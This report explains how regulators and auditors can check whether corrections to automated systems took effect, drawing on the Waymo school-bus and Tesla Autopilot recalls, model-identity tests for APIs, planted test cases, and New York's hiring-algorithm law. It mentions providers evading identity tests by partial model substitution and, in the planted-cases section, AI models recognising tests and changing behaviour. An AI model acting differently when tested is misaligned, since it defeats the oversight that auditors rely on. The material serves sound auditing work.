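The order is only a rough guide. A fall in harm is closest to the decision's purpose, but it can take months to appear and may have other causes. A complete set of usage records is also better evidence than a careless outside test. An agency should therefore look for two kinds of evidence that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

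Records help only if someone looks at them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people at Anthropic review at most about one in a million records of what the company's AI agents do. Checking that a model has been withdrawn is easier, because a program can count the requests that still go to it, as long as the records cover every account.

### Waymo and the school buses

Two repairs to vehicle software show how much can go wrong between changing a setting and reducing harm. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, described the first in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo reported that a software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September 2025 introduced a fault. Some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove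 on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo found the cause in October, tested a repair, and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The recall it filed on 10 December did not change any of the vehicles, because they all already had the new software.

The school district in Austin, Texas, could check the repair because it has cameras on all 519 of its buses. On 20 November the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times that school year. Five of these violations came after Waymo said in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January.

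| Period | Violations in Austin |
|---|---|
| Start of the school year to 5 November 2025 | 14 |
| 5 to 20 November | 5 |
| 20 November to mid-January 2026 | 5 |

Some of the five violations in the middle row may involve cars still waiting for the repair, but the five in the last row happened after Waymo had finished installing it.

Waymo told a local television station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update (FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). Austin counted too few violations to confirm or refute this. The district had counted 1.5 violations a week before its letter, and the last row covers roughly five weeks of school, excluding holidays. Even if the old rate had continued, the chance of five or fewer violations in that time would be about one in four.

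Waymo's repair may have dealt with only one of several causes. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the 19 violations Austin had already counted. A violation on 12 January was at least partly due to a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing how the car responds when it is in a bus's way would not have corrected that answer.

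A joint test also failed to show whether the correction had worked. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. A short test can easily miss a rare fault. If a car fails in one of every 1,000 encounters with a bus, a test of 100 encounters has a 90% chance of missing the fault.

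On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025, but gives no figures. In Austin's count to mid-January, at most 10 of the 24 violations came after 5 November, so NHTSA must be including later incidents or other cities. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine violations in Atlanta between May 2025 and late January.

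The inquiry is still open and covers 2,895 vehicles. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera records it and the police decide to act. But if Austin's cameras have been running as before, the behaviour has probably become much rarer. In that case, the improvement would have come months after Waymo first said it had solved the problem.

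### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. The regulator found 467 of them relevant to its concern that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and 13 of those were fatal. On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled just over two million cars to install a software repair, which included stricter attention checks, larger warnings on some models, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

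NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, have the repair. But that is only a count of installations. One part of the repair, a simpler way to turn Autopilot on and off, was optional for cars already on the road. Drivers had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change the setting while driving.

In April 2024, four months after the recall, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair worked (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). It had already found 20 crashes in cars with the repair installed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, sorts them into the same types as the earlier crashes:

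| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the repair installed |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The drop from 467 crashes to 20 doesn't show whether the repair worked, because the second count covers only a few months. A proper comparison would require the number of miles people drove using Autopilot with and without the repair, and NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures week by week. The proportions of each type of crash are almost identical in the two counts, so there is no sign that the repair prevented one type more than another, although 20 crashes are too few to be sure.

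NHTSA's own test gave more direct evidence. Its testers covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between repaired and unrepaired cars in when the warnings began.

More than two and a half years later, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. Newer crash figures don't show whether the correction worked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, but that figure combines Autopilot with Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system and isn't adjusted for distance driven.

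Even closing an investigation does not prove that the repair worked. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature for moving a parked car by phone, after Tesla had updated the software. The regulator warned that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. In July it closed another investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, because drivers had faced little demonstrated danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That reason does not depend on whether anyone had fixed the cause.

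### How many checks are enough

An auditor can check a correction by sending random requests through the routes it was meant to close. If 0.1% of requests on those routes still reached the withdrawn model, the chance that none of 3,000 random requests would reach it is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if none of the 3,000 does, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of requests on the sampled routes still reach the model.

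A simple shortcut gives nearly the same answer for other numbers:

Upper limit on residual use ≈ 3 ÷ number of checks without a hit

With no hits, the limit is 1% after 300 checks and 0.01% after 30,000. A single hit in 3,000 checks raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on the system. If a system has 1,000 uses a day, 0.1% means at most one hit a day, but a model that receives a million requests a day could still be answering 1,000 of them.

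The rule requires the checks to be chosen at random, and it gives only an overall figure. If the regional office handles 1% of the agency's applications, about 30 of the 3,000 checks will fall there. Thirty checks without a hit can rule out only a rate above about 10% in that office, so an auditor who suspects a particular office should sample it separately.

However many checks the auditor makes, they say nothing about routes that nobody listed, such as the contractor's own account.

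### Finding out which model is answering

An auditor can check a correction by sending requests to the model, but only if the auditor can tell which model is replying. The provider may label answers with the new model's name while the old model still produces them, and customers see only the text. Researchers have developed statistical tests for this problem, mostly because customers worry that providers secretly substitute cheaper models.

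*Model Equality Testing* (2024) set out the basic method. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the API, then compares the two sets of answers. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers to the same prompt. But if both sets come from the same model, an API answer should on average be as similar to a trusted answer as two trusted answers are to each other. The test measures similarity by lining up two answers and counting the positions where their characters or words differ. If the gap between the sets is so large that chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that they come from different sources.

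With about ten answers per prompt, or 250 API requests for 25 prompts, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In summer 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had matched, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two. A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider substituted another model, though, because compressing a model to save money also changes its answers.

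Suppose an auditor tests 100 hosts, 10 of which are still serving a withdrawn model under a new name. At these error rates, a single round of tests would flag about eight of those 10 and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90. Retesting every flagged host with fresh prompts would clear nearly all the wrongly flagged ones, but only about six of the 10 real cases would still be flagged.

Newer tests need fewer requests or catch smaller changes. *DiFR* (2025) describes one by Zhu and colleagues that compares a single API answer for each prompt with typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model. The auditor ranks the API's answer among the local ones by how probable the local model finds it. Over many prompts, the ranks spread evenly if the models are the same, so bunched ranks show that something has changed. The test is hard for the provider to spot because it sends only one ordinary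 request per prompt. In *DiFR*'s own method, the provider and the auditor share the "seed" that fixes the model's random choices, so the auditor can predict almost every word. This method can detect heavy compression from about 300 tokens (words or parts of words), but it needs the provider's cooperation.

A dishonest provider can evade tests that use only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) showed that such tests struggle when a provider substitutes the model for only some requests. If the old model answers 5% of requests, it produces only about 12 of 250 test answers, and the other 238 make the difference hard to detect. The risk is greatest among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three of them and found that the model failed an identity check in about 46% of tests.

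To confirm a withdrawal, the auditor needs samples from the withdrawn model for comparison. For a closed model, somebody must collect these samples before the provider switches it off, so the withdrawal order should require this.

### Planted cases

Airport X-ray operators see real weapons so rarely that a month without a find is weak evidence of how well they are looking. Screening software therefore inserts images of guns and knives into scans of real bags and records whether the operator notices them. Investigators also run undercover tests with real objects. In 2015 ABC News reported that investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

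The same method works for AI systems. The benefits agency can submit invented applications that the old model would certainly have flagged. If any office returns a fraud flag, the old model is still running there, regardless of the contractor's records. The agency must then delete the invented applications before anyone pays them.

Planted cases also measure how much a filter misses. If an auditor plants 50 forbidden requests and the filter blocks 45, its estimated coverage is 90%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 97%. If the filter records 900 blocked requests a day, people are probably making about 1,000 attempts, including about 100 that get through and don't appear in those records.

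The same correction applies to the sampling rule. If an auditor's checks recognise the withdrawn model only 80% of the time, the limit after 3,000 checks is 0.125% (0.1% ÷ 0.8) rather than 0.1%.

The planted cases have to closely resemble real ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that AI models are increasingly able to recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Human reviewers may also learn to spot the planted cases. Auditors can plant only the tricks they know about, so a high score does not guarantee protection against a new jailbreak.

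### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Weak checking can make a widely ignored rule look well obeyed. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers who use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as an ordinary applicant would. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only software that replaces or largely determines a human decision, and each employer judges whether its own software qualifies. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or uses no such software.

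The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have found out by asking for records, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller's audit of its enforcement, published in December 2025, found that the department had received only two complaints in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring software, three-quarters never reached the right department, so the low number of complaints was not evidence that violations were rare.

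The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors had not proved that all 17 were real, but even if only half were, the department had missed most of the real ones.

Even full compliance would not guarantee less harm. The law requires employers to publish an audit but sets no passing mark, so an employer can report that its software selects far fewer women than men and keep using it.

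### Proof that a company has deleted a model

Since 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered several companies to delete algorithms built from data they had obtained or used improperly. The FTC relies mainly on the companies' own statements as proof of deletion. Its 2021 order against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, allowed 90 days to delete the resulting models. The company then had to confirm the deletion in writing under penalty of perjury.

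A sworn statement is stronger evidence than a press release, because the person who signs it can go to prison for lying. It can still be wrong by honest mistake, since the signatory may not know about a backup, a copy on a former employee's laptop or a newer model that engineers trained with the old one's help. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid addressed part of this problem by requiring the company to direct outside firms to delete their copies too. FTC orders also usually let the agency demand further reports and records, so it can check statements it doubts.

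No technical test can prove that a model no longer exists anywhere, because a copy that nobody runs leaves no trace. But a regulator can ask for better evidence than a signed statement that the model was deleted. Before the deletion, the company could list every copy of the model and every model derived from it, with a digital fingerprint of each file. Afterward, an inspector could search the company's storage for those fingerprints and test its remaining products for answers that match the deleted model's. The search can find forgotten copies, but it would miss any that someone had altered to hide them, because altering a file changes its fingerprint.

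### Who checks, when, and in how much secrecy

The organisation that made a correction should test it first, since it knows the system best and can act on what it finds. Somebody with separate evidence should check as well, because Waymo's violations continued even though its validation succeeded. Austin's school district was well placed to check because it had its own cameras and a strong interest in the answer. NHTSA also learned from the district's letter, and Tanya Topka, the head of its defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had made a suitable repair and would file a recall. A regulator that depends on such letters will miss problems in places without cameras.

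Pistillo and colleagues propose a common standard for AI companies' internal systems, under which the companies would report directly to government. These reports would still be the companies' own statements, so officials would need the right to plant test cases and inspect records themselves.

The first test should come as soon as the change is supposed to have reached every copy. Further tests should follow every software update, since an update caused Waymo's fault. Tesla also changed the sensitivity of one of its new attention checks after installing the repair, so a test on the first day would not have covered the system drivers later used.

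Between updates, how often to check should depend on how quickly a fault causes harm. A fault that returns at a random moment lasts, on average, half the interval between checks before it is found. The fraud model wrongly stops two payments a day, so its fault would stop an average of about seven payments before being found with weekly checks, or about 90 with checks every 90 days.

Secrecy limits who can check and what they can publish, but it seldom rules out checking. A provider shouldn't see test prompts in advance, because it could adjust the model to pass them. An auditor can protect customers' privacy by counting requests without reading them. For classified systems, a cleared inspector general could examine the records and publish only the date of the check, how many routes they checked, and how many were still open. Similarly, the Pentagon could disclose the date of the last request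 to Claude and the number of exemptions without revealing what anyone had used Claude for.
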